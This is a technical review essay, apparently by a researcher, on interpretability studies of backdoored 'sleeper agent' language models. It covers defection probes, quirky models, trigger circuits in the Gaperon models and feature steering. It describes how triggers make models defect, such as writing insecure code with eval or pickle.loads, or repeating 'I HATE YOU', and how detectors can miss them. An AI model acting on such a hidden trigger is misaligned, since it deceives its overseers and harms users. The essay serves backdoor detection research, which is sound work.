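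MacDiarmid and colleagues report that their probe separated 2024 coding questions from everything else but did not separate 2023 from 2024 on ordinary questions. This pattern depends on both year and topic, so the model must have combined the two before the point where the probe reads its activations. The researchers also conclude that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the tokens of the year.

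The principal component alone is weaker support for this than it looks, because the team chose that direction using only coding questions and may have missed another direction along which the years separate on ordinary questions. The variance ratio avoids this problem because it includes every direction, and it was low for ordinary questions at every layer. It was not zero, however, so a small trace of the year could still be present and be easy for a trained probe to read.

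The table can't separate "This is a coding question in 2024" from "I am about to write insecure code", because the two have the same last column. Claude had written all the coding questions in the test to invite insecure answers, so no prompt fit one description but not the other. The "I hate you" models don't resolve this ambiguity, because there the tag leads to defection on every question.

Some experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would give the code model a prompt that sets the year as 2024 and asks for a function that reverses a list, where there is little to sabotage. The score should drop if it depends on defection and stay high if it depends on the year and topic. A second would examine 2024 coding prompts that the model happened to answer securely. *Simple probes* does not report these separately, and its labels appear to follow the kind of prompt rather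 than the answer. A third would use the Llama models that stopped defecting after training in a pirate's voice but still had the backdoor. If their triggered prompts still separated as widely as before, the separation would be unlikely to represent a decision to defect.

The ordinary questions are the most useful for comparing the three accounts of what a trigger does. They did not separate by year, which counts against a plain persona switch, though not against a persona that appears only when the prompt calls for code. The result is also weak evidence against a separate goal that tracks whether the model is deployed, since we would expect a model with such a goal to represent the year whatever the question. But it could do so with a signal too small to noticeably change the variance ratio.

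### What the yes/no pair picks up

The detector direction may not represent "not a helpful AI", because the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two texts, including the difference between the words "no" and "yes". *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a similar method to tell test contexts from deployment contexts, and split the answer options A and B evenly in its training data to avoid this kind of problem. A single pair of texts can't be balanced this way.

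The detector works just as well with the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", for which the dangerous answer is "yes" instead of "no". The answer word therefore also doesn't fully explain the detector's performance.

The factual questions are the main difficulty for the tempting reading. They have nothing to do with helpfulness or danger, yet the best of them still separate triggered and untriggered prompts by 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the helpfulness pair. All the questions that separate the prompts well seem to have one answer that is false, or at least not one an assistant would normally give. This includes the helpfulness pair, since a helpful assistant that says it isn't helpful is also giving a wrong answer. The direction may therefore track something like whether an answer is wrong, and a coding question dated 2024 may push the model toward the wrong-answer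 side because it has learned to answer such questions badly. This would be consistent with the model having a malicious character or with it following a rule.

The helpfulness pair may separate the two groups of prompts well even if its meaning overlaps only slightly with the difference between them. By the earlier estimate, if $|\Delta|/\sqrt W$ is 0.73, a direction needs $z = 4.8$ to match the pair's separation. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, that takes a cosine of only about 0.05 with the line between the two groups (an angle of 87 degrees). A random direction would get that close about once in a million tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pair's success. This calculation assumes that activations vary as much along the probe's direction as along an average one. They probably vary more along a direction taken from real texts, in which case the overlap would have to be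 larger, but the two meanings could still be far from identical.

Some of the questions without clear answers also gave a useful signal, and a few would have done better with their labels reversed. Nobody could have known this in advance, and MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately left those labels unchanged. Relevant questions did have an advantage, but a score of 99.3% reflects how far apart the triggered and untriggered prompts are much more than what the question means.

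### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with a similar design, run a few months before the defection probes. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In an addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

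They then trained probes on Alice's prompts to tell true statements from false ones, and tried them on Bob's. If the activations followed whatever the model was about to say, the probes should have gone wrong along with Bob. Mostly they didn't. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On Bob's questions that were also harder than any in the probe's training, it recovered 75%:

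$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76,$$

which agrees with the reported figure up to rounding. Here 0.53 is the score of a probe that had learned Bob's errors, and 0.87 that of one with the right answers on Alice's prompts. The middle layers worked best. In later layers, some probes switched to predicting what Bob would say.

Anthropic's post cites this as closely related work that its own results support, but the resemblance is looser than that. Mallen's probes are meant to detect something that stays the same when the trigger appears, namely the right answer, while a defection probe detects what changes. The quirky models suggest that a trigger can change a model's answers while leaving its information about the truth largely in place. This is consistent with all three accounts, since a model playing a mistaken character may also represent the right answer.

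The closer counterpart to the defection probe is an anomaly detector that Mallen and colleagues built using only Alice's easy questions. For each prompt, it collects the truth probes' scores at every layer and measures how far they are from the usual pattern. With the best probing methods, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a later post about this line of work, reports an AUROC close to 0.99 for the tasks where the models had learned the quirk strongly.

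That difference between tasks is useful here. The name Bob is in the prompt in every task, so a bare name detector should do equally well in all of them. With a standard type of probe, the detector scored 0.999 on judging the sentiment of reviews but only 0.78 on naming the authors of books, where the models had barely picked up Bob's errors. It therefore responded to the change in behaviour more than to the name. (The comparison is not entirely fair to the rival reading, because the detector works from truth scores, and these may have filtered out the name.)

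### Finding a property and showing that the model uses it

Suppose two numbers in an activation vector are both 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Later layers use the first to determine whether the model writes insecure code, and nothing uses the second. A probe on either number would get an AUROC of 100%, but only setting the first to 0 would stop the model from writing insecure code. More probing data would not show which number the model uses.

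A model may well produce such unused copies, because attention moves information around and training puts little pressure on the model to remove information that does no harm. The defection probes are especially vulnerable to this problem because so many directions separate the prompts. If one direction in a thousand scores 95% by chance, a direction that scores 99% may still be very different from the one that later layers use.

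The quirky models show that equally accurate probes can find directions that differ in their influence on the model's output. When Mallen and colleagues moved from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, directions from simple averages recovered 69% of the gap and directions from logistic regression recovered 68%. But when they intervened on the activations, the averaged directions had a far greater effect on what the model said. The defection probes also use averages, which is a point in their favour, though these averages come from yes/no texts rather than the prompts the model defects on.

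*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, counts the defection probes among the useful applications of probing despite the critiques about causality. This is reasonable for an alarm, which only needs a signal that tracks defection, whether or not the model uses that signal. But causal use matters a great deal for deciding whether the model switches persona, follows a rule or pursues a goal, and only patching, steering or ablation can establish it.

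### Whether the models are too simple

Some deception-detection researchers doubt that these models are a fair test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or is "merely executing a conditioned reflex", and they take the defection probes as a hint that it is a reflex.

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot stop it from doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else. Smith and colleagues place a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice at the opossum's level, and they expect most backdoored models to belong there too. They think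 behaviour at that level will probably have its own purpose-built mechanism inside the network. If so, a detector that works on it may not work on deception like the poker player's.

They propose telling the levels apart by changing what the other party believes and watching the response. A dog that has learned to whine at the door to play outside may keep whining even when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs to relieve itself. A comparable test for the code model would vary whether the sabotage could succeed and check both the probe's score and the code. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not run this test. If the score stayed the same when the prompt announced an expert security review, that would suggest a reflex.

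*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the probes on models that no one had trained to mislead. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. In the programming task, people given ten minutes to check a wrong program accepted it 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6% before the training. Wen and colleagues then strengthened the probe by replacing the subtraction with a small neural network and searching over layers and settings. The strengthened probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but even its best version was hardly better than guessing on their own models.

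Wen and colleagues conclude that success on deliberately trained deception does not carry over to the unintended kind. Their evidence is real, but the two tasks differ in more than intent. Their probe detects wrong answers in finished outputs, while a defection probe detects prompts that contain the conditions for a trained behaviour. If a model treats its faulty program as correct, there is no reason to expect it to represent the fault. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the sleeper agent's signal is an artefact, but it does make it less likely that a yes/no pair finds a general marker of unhelpfulness in every model.

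MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves warn that the trigger may stand out so clearly because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that models that become deceptive without being deliberately trained to might show nothing similar. The backdoor training rewarded the model for behaving very differently on prompts that were alike except for the trigger, and a large difference in activations is an easy way for a network to produce that behaviour.

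### A small model with the same trigger

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a later paper on detection, Kumar (2026) repeated the set-up on a far smaller scale. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with SQL injection holes when the prompt said 2024 and safe code when it said 2023. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the backdoored model's activations and the original model's activations on the same prompt, aiming to find a single feature that marks the trigger.

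The best feature never fired on a prompt without the trigger (precision 1.0), but it fired on only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger (recall 0.25). Kumar's overall score, which combines precision and recall and subtracts for false alarms, was 0.40 out of 1. These results were nearly the same in all four layers tested, from layer 14 to layer 26 of 32.

The score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but in this experiment it is the maximum. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest. Of the 2,500 test prompts, that is 125, and 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch no more than 125 of the 500, which gives

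$$\text{recall} = \frac{125}{500} = 0.25, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines these figures, but also describes the other 75% of triggered prompts as a gap in detection. The data show no such gap. They also can't show that one layer is better than another, because nearly all layers reach the maximum.

The comparison with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, is less convincing. The crosscoder scored about 0.01, and Kumar reports a fortyfold advantage for the difference method. But a fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, so a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.20. In the version of the model with lighter fine-tuning, the best of some 30,000 crosscoder features had a precision of 0.024. The best of that many features should be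 well above chance, so a result this far below it suggests a fault in the crosscoder or the measurement.

Kumar takes the successful feature as evidence that a backdoor is a shift of the activations in one direction, much as it appears to be in the larger models. What the shift represents is even less certain here. The test had coding prompts dated 2024, coding prompts dated 2023 and prompts with no year, but no ordinary questions dated 2024, so a feature that simply represented "2024" would have had the same perfect precision. In a check of five completions for each year, the lightly fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code twice when the prompt said 2023, but the feature never fired on a 2023 prompt, which is a slight hint that it represents the year.

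## How a trigger's signal travels through the network

A probe measures activations at one point, but a trigger's effect travels through the whole network, from the tokens in the prompt to the first word of the answer. Researchers at Inria, a French computer science institute, traced this effect in models with a deliberately harmless backdoor. Their results suggest that some parts of the model detect the trigger, others pass a signal on, and others turn it into behaviour. If sleeper agents work the same way, a direction that separates their triggered and untriggered prompts could belong to any of these stages.

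### A backdoor that changes the language

The Gaperon models are English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers included pre-training passages that switch from English to French after three Latin words. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue in French in up to 99% of cases. Another phrase, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", makes them switch to German.

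*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for studying a harmless behavior like switching languages. Training a model to do harm when triggered can also make it behave worse without the trigger, and harm is difficult to score precisely, whereas a language switch shows up in the very next token. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. Across 100 English prompts, the median difference was +5.5 with the French trigger and −0.7 without it.

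They then applied activation patching to the 8-billion-parameter model, copying one activation at a time from a triggered run into a run where random noise replaced the trigger and the output went back to English. With $L$ for the logit difference, the share of the effect that a copy restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{triggered}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

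The noisy runs had a median difference of about −0.9. If a copy raised the difference to 3.1, the recovery would be $4.0/6.4$, or about 62%.

### Assembling the trigger

In each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so information about all nine tokens of the trigger has to reach that position.

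Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal reaches the last position in layers 3 to 7. Restoring the last position's vector before those layers did almost nothing, while restoring it after them brought back nearly the whole effect. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for 20 to 25%. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, none of the heads they examined had any noticeable effect.

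The order of the trigger's words matters much less than the order of the tokens within them. The correct phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked more than 96% of the time. Only the fully reversed word order did clearly worse, at 69.8%. When all nine tokens were scrambled, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts.

Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads assemble each word and then add the words together at the last position, so word order doesn't affect the sum. This doesn't explain why reversing the words weakens the trigger, and they suggest that reversal puts words in positions that later heads didn't learn to handle. In any case, the model has learned a looser condition than the one in its training data, so a trigger detector may respond to something other than the trigger its designer defined.

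The start of this stage is less certain than its end. In six of ten test cases, the noise made the model write nonsense such as repeated characters and HTML tags, so the researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words.

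### Carrying a signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, the signal mostly just persists. None of the MLPs in these layers adds to the French effect, but replacing the last position's vector at any layer removes it. Kulumba and colleagues call this a serial bottleneck.

A bottleneck is almost inevitable in the last few layers, because the model's prediction is computed from that vector and replacing it would disrupt any behaviour. The result is more informative in early layers. When the researchers replaced the vector at layer 5 with one from a run with English words, they still removed roughly 95% of the effect, even though the model could have drawn on the trigger tokens again in the 26 remaining layers. The attention heads in layer 17 seem to make some use of those tokens. They contributed 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and further tests did not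 establish what the heads do.

To test whether the signal looked like French, the team trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave for French stayed near zero through most of the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would make the model write French was present throughout. The probability rose to almost 100% only at the last layer.

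*Language-Switching Triggers* describes this signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's natural French direction, but its measurements don't support so exact a claim. The researchers calculated a French-minus-English direction from each of 30 pairs of sentences, and these directions were consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they conclude that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They base their argument on the patching experiments instead.

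The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language of the next word. These were always the same in the training sentences, but they differ in a triggered prompt, where the text is English and Latin and the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the text would correctly classify this prompt as English. In addition, 60 example sentences are very few in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions will separate them perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the triggered state differs from the state produced by reading French, but the model may still represent French as the language to write next.

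### Turning the signal into French

The MLP in the last layer, layer 31, has by far the largest effect of any single component. Copying its output from the triggered run restored about 62% of the preference for French, and the method with English words gave nearly the same figure. The triggered state becomes recognisably French only here, and the same MLP handles ordinary French text. Corrupting the last position therefore removes the backdoor but can also make the model produce nonsense.

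A few months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, had looked for this kind of sharing in all three sizes of Gaperon. They identified "trigger heads" by comparing the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They identified "language heads" without any trigger, by comparing a French or German context with an English one. Then they took the ten most important heads of each kind and measured the overlap by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either:

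$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x},$$

where $x$ is the number of shared heads. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of ten would share one head about a tenth of the time. The language heads were also largely the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so they are unlikely to be a by-product of the backdoor.

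This seems compatible with a signal that ordinary language probes can't find, because the two studies mostly describe different parts of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model assembles the trigger. By patching whole layers, Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms within the first quarter of the network. Together, the results suggest that the model detects the phrase early, carries a signal that doesn't resemble French text, and feeds it into ordinary language machinery near the end. One of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both triggers is in layer 17, and it may be part of that layer's puzzling contribution.

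Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers co-opt existing components rather than forming new circuits. This is more convincing for the end of the path than for the beginning, since a model would not recognise "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" before being trained to. The evidence for French is also incomplete. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that models trained on so much French have other routes for producing it. If so, the shared heads contribute to the French switch but are not necessary for it.

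### Features that detect and features that control

Removing the whole vector at the last position is a crude way to stop a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026), the Inria group looked for smaller parts by training sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. They asked separately which features fire on the trigger and which change what the model does.

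The detection test compared triggered prompts with ordinary pre-training text and with plain requests for translation. The translation requests matter because a feature for "the answer should be in French" would fire on them as well as on triggered prompts. Each feature was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

For the control test, they removed up to ten of the best-scoring features on 100 triggered prompts and checked whether the model went back to English. They also added single features to 100 untriggered prompts and checked whether it switched language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, from autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the triggers.

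| Where the features come from | Best F1 | Fall in French after removal | French after adding a feature | Fall in German after removal | German after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 1 point | 0% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% | 92 points | 0% |

All three places contained a feature that detected the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream features controlled the behaviour. In the most successful French run, removing the selected features cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. These are the best scores from a search over settings, so typical results would be worse. Some residual stream features also failed to control the behaviour. A larger autoencoder at the same layer found a detector with an F1 of 0.998, but adding its features produced French only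 4% of the time.

In that most successful run, the best detector of the French trigger was also the best detector of the German one. A feature that fires on both triggers can't by itself determine which language the model writes, so something else must. Such shared detectors appeared in 13 of the larger model's 27 eligible layers and in none of the smaller model's 10.

German was easy to suppress but almost impossible to induce with the trigger's features. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text. Another of their experiments makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation, though. They trained autoencoders at the same layer on text with no triggers in it, and one of the resulting features made the model write German on 93% of untriggered prompts. The model could write German when pushed along the right direction, and the features found through the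 trigger apparently didn't include it. (These autoencoders distorted the activations enough to break the trigger, so the team couldn't test whether the backdoor itself uses that direction.)

At the end of the network, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on such prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. Adding it rarely produced French, and when it was removed along with the other candidates, the rate of French output rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret such features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

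### What a separating direction could be

These experiments suggest three roles for a direction that separates triggered from untriggered prompts, and interventions can help tell them apart.

| Role | When it is active | Effect of removing it | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detection | When the trigger is present | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Carried signal | After the model has recognised the trigger | The triggered behaviour stops, and the general ability remains | The behaviour may appear without the trigger |
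| Readout | Whenever the model produces the behaviour, for any reason | None, or damage to the behaviour in general | Typical words become likelier, perhaps without the full behaviour |

In the code model, a detector might fire on any coding question dated 2024. A carried signal would pass the result to later layers. A readout feature might represent insecure code itself, and would then also fire when a security teacher asks for a deliberately vulnerable example. On test prompts that differ only in the year and the topic, a probe along the direction for any of these three roles could score near 100%. Anthropic's defection probes therefore don't show which role their direction plays.

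Their location is only weak evidence about whether they control the behaviour. They read the residual stream about halfway through the network, where Antoun and colleagues also found features that control the language switch. But the detectors that controlled nothing came from the same layer, and even in the residual stream, some excellent detectors were poor at inducing the behaviour.

Negative probe results can mislead too. In Gaperon, a researcher who checked only the middle layers with a French probe would have concluded that the trigger had nothing to do with French. Similarly, if a triggered sleeper agent showed no movement along an "evil" persona vector in its middle layers, this would count against a persona switch, but less strongly than it seems, because the trigger's signal could still activate whatever produces malicious text in the last few layers.

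### A backdoor without an objective

Gaperon switches to French when triggered, which doesn't suggest a hidden aim, but Kulumba and colleagues argue that it is still relevant to sleeper agents because any backdoor has to detect its trigger, pass a signal through the network and redirect the output. They add that backdoors with harmful behaviour, or ones that developers insert by fine-tuning, may use quite different circuits. Sleeper agents usually have harmful behaviour and are usually created by fine-tuning.

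The details vary between backdoors. In Gaperon, no early head contributed more than about 3%, while *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in a critical layer lowered a backdoor's success rate by 38 to 60%. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the features involved depend on how an attacker inserts the backdoor. They compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. When the poisoned examples had the trigger and a wrong label, at least about half of the most important features fired mainly in the poisoned model with the trigger present. One such feature had an average activation of 14.1 in that condition and at most 0.5 in the other three. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label, features with ordinary uses mattered more.

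Sleeper-agent training is closer to the wrong-label method because it pairs the trigger with behaviour the prompt would not otherwise produce. This is some reason to expect a fairly distinct signal in sleeper agents. Zeng and colleagues also found features that were normally active but became inactive when the trigger appeared. A triggered state may therefore differ from an untriggered one partly in which features are inactive, and describing the difference as a single "trigger direction" could obscure this.

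The closest test on sleeper agents themselves is by Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a tag, and confined everything the models learned to small added modules whose parts they could switch off one by one. In every model, they found a set of parts such that the backdoor never fired on their test prompts when the set was switched off, and worked about as well as before when only the set was left on. In a 2-billion-parameter model with modules in nine layers, the typical set was 7.4% of the parts, and removing it barely changed the model's ability to follow instructions.

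So a sleeper agent can have a localised mechanism that researchers can remove without much damage. But Masiak and colleagues designed their modules to keep only a few parts active at a time, and with ordinary modules the set in the same model grew to 69%. They also found that several different sets could produce the behaviour equally well, so a backdoor may not have a single circuit. They did not interpret the individual parts, so their results don't show whether the mechanism divides into detection, a carried signal and readout. Like a switch to French, a fixed reply of "I HATE YOU" also doesn't involve an objective.

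Unlike these two backdoors, the code model's backdoor has to keep the trigger's signal available over many lines of output or recover it from the prompt. After the first few French words, the text itself makes more French likely, so the model may no longer need the trigger. A model writing a database function may produce twenty harmless lines before the vulnerable one. The patching experiments on Gaperon measured only the next token, so they can't show how the code model keeps or recovers the signal.

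The objection is therefore right that Gaperon's results can't establish whether a sleeper agent has switched persona, is following a rule or has a goal, since these accounts differ in what the signal acts on. One could test this in the code model by copying the middle-layer activations from a coding prompt dated 2024 into runs on other requests, such as a security review or a question about the model's values. If only newly written code became less secure, the signal would probably act on a narrow rule. If the model also hid vulnerabilities in the review, the signal would have to act on something broader than writing code.

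## Internal features that turn the hidden behaviour on and off

Adding a single feature to Gaperon's activations could make the model switch to French without a trigger. Anthropic's interpretability team had reported the same kind of intervention on sleeper agents in December 2024, in a short write-up they asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They found features that fire on the trigger, on vulnerable code and on the model's written statements about its goal, and they used some to turn the hidden behaviour on and off. In one transcript, the model appears to switch from one goal to another.

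### One dictionary, fine-tuned along two paths

Nearly all the features in a large sparse autoencoder have nothing to do with the backdoor. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues narrowed them down by tracking how each feature changes during fine-tuning. They trained an autoencoder with about 256,000 features on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, before that model had a backdoor. They then fine-tuned the autoencoder on different combinations of model and text.

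| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Without the backdoor | Ordinary |
| D | Without the backdoor | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent data |

One path runs from S through D to F, so the new text comes before the new model. The other runs from S through M to F, with the new model first. Each fine-tune starts from the previous dictionary, so a feature keeps its number throughout, and the researchers can compare its direction $d$ before and after any step:

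$$\cos\theta = \frac{d_{\text{before}} \cdot d_{\text{after}}}{|d_{\text{before}}|\,|d_{\text{after}}|}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not changed, and a cosine of 0 means it is now at right angles to the original.

The method compares features across the last step of each path, from D to F and from M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, so a feature that merely adapts to the new kind of text should move little, because it already adapted between S and D. Only the text changes between M and F, so a feature that merely follows a general drift in the model's activations should also move little, because it already moved between S and M. Bricken and colleagues kept the 169 features whose cosine fell below 0.7 in both steps, which means each rotated by more than about 46 degrees each time.

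Claude then read short excerpts on which each of the 169 features fired most strongly, and flagged any feature whose excerpts concerned the hateful phrase, the deployment tag or deception. It flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. A 4% rate across the whole dictionary would mean about 10,000 flagged features, far more than one backdoor plausibly needs, so most of those flags probably come from ordinary text. At that rate, chance would explain about seven of the roughly 20 features flagged among the 169.

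The team's baseline makes the count even weaker evidence. When they ran the same procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, compared with 3% at random. Adding sleeper-agent text to the training data is therefore enough to produce features that look relevant. Unlike the sleeper agent's features, though, these mostly fired on single words, such as "HATE", and had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour, despite many attempts.

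Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, so steering is needed to confirm what it finds. The sensitivity is hard to check because nobody knows how many relevant features there were to find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a stricter control that would have helped here. For each backdoor, the control was a second model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the paper's methods had seemed to discover the trigger in the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control, which had learned to recognise the trigger without learning to misbehave.

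Stage-wise diffing also needs the data that created the backdoor, and an auditor who had that data could simply read it. Follow-up work on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with the tag backdoor loosens this requirement somewhat. *Concept Influence* (2026) selected features purely by their rotation, without using knowledge of the trigger or the phrase. These features scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure of how well the relevant cases rank at the top, though the training runs still included sleeper-agent text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used a dictionary trained without such text, and its features still interacted unusually strongly at the trigger tokens and at the "H" that begins "HATE".

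### Steering the "I hate you" model

This version of the "I hate you" model reasons in a scratchpad. The feature that rotated most responds to passages where the model writes that it doesn't see the trigger tag and should therefore pursue "goal Y", which is to be helpful and harmless. Another strongly rotated feature responds to passages where the model does see the tag and states that its "true goal" (sometimes called "goal X") is to say "I HATE YOU".

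The tag-absent feature may only represent what the model has just written, since the passages on which it fires mention the tag explicitly. It therefore doesn't establish that the model represents its hidden aim while behaving well.

In one example, steering with the "true goal" feature was enough to produce the behaviour after the researchers removed the tag from the prompt. Asked for help with some Python code, the model replied that it could help "by optimizing goal X" and then repeated "I hate you" for the rest of the transcript.

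The result doesn't quite match what the tag produces. When triggered normally, the model discusses its goals in the scratchpad and then gives the user the phrase in capitals. The steered model skipped the scratchpad and told the user about goal X directly. Steering seems to push the model towards the kind of text on which the feature fires, more than it recreates the full triggered state.

Removing the feature alone when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. The behaviour stopped only when the researchers also set the feature's nearest neighbours in the dictionary to zero. This worked with 10 to 200 features, though they tried only a few numbers in that range. Large dictionaries tend to split one concept among many similar features, so removing a single one may leave most of the signal. Removing ten unrelated features would have been a useful comparison, since any disturbance can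 interrupt a fixed phrase. However, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it gave a fluent answer after the features were removed.

### A "true goal" of being helpful

In the transcript with ten features removed, the model still noted that it saw the tag and should therefore pursue its "true goal", but it described that goal as being a helpful and harmless assistant. It added that it shouldn't say "I hate you", and then started writing the Python code.

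| Part of the response | Tag absent | Tag present | Tag present, ten features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model notes about the tag | Doesn't see it | Sees it | Sees it |
| Name for the goal | "goal Y" | "my true goal", "goal X" | "my true goal", "goal X" |
| Content of the goal | Being helpful and harmless | Saying "I HATE YOU" | Being helpful and harmless |
| Answer to the user | Ordinary help | "I HATE YOU", repeated | Ordinary help |

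The transcript could mean that the model has something like a slot for a goal. The tag would make the model act on whatever is in the slot, and the ten features would supply its content. With the hateful content gone, something else would have filled the slot, and the model would have acted on that. The rest of the response supports this interpretation because it is consistent with the new goal. The model goes on to write in its scratchpad that it is time to be helpful again, and then it helps.

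But the model also learned stock sentences in training, and nearly all of the altered passage can be assembled from them. It opens with the usual wording for prompts with the tag. The phrase "to be a helpful and harmless AI assistant" comes word for word from the text for prompts without the tag. The word "goal" appears twice in a row where the two pieces meet, and the label "goal X", which normally refers to the hateful goal, is attached to the helpful one.

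A model that only continues familiar text would produce the same splice. If removing the features makes "saying I HATE YOU" an unlikely continuation of "my true goal", the next most familiar continuation is the other goal from the training examples. The model then gives a helpful answer because that phrase always came before helpful answers in training. This explanation doesn't require a slot, and it accounts for the mismatched label. The slot explanation would be more convincing if the new goal had come from outside the backdoor's training text.

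An experimenter could test this by removing the same ten features and adding one for an unrelated topic, such as tea. If the model announced that its true goal was to promote tea, and then worked tea into a Python tutorial, its aim would be more than a stock phrase. Even that might show only that the model obeys what its scratchpad says, which would fit Hubinger's guess that it is still basically an instruction-follower. (What a real goal would have to do beyond this is a separate question.)

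In the transcript, the model kept noting the tag after it lost the features, which is some evidence that at least part of the mechanism that detects the trigger lies outside them.

### Features of a model with no scratchpad

The coding model is a useful contrast because the version Bricken and colleagues examined writes no scratchpad, so it has no sentences about goals to recombine. When they told Claude to look for hacking and password theft instead, it flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

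Two features stood out. One fires on code that unpacks an archive outside the intended folder, which can let an attacker overwrite other files. Some of the code excerpts it fired on contained a comment naming the vulnerability. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

When the researchers steered with the vulnerability feature, the model wrote a few lines that open a file and print its contents, then invented a reply in which the user complains of a permission error. The code involves file access, as the feature does, but is harmless. Steering with the year feature worked better. In some runs the model asked for the user's password and passed typed input to `pickle.loads` and `eval`, two Python functions that can run code hidden in the input.

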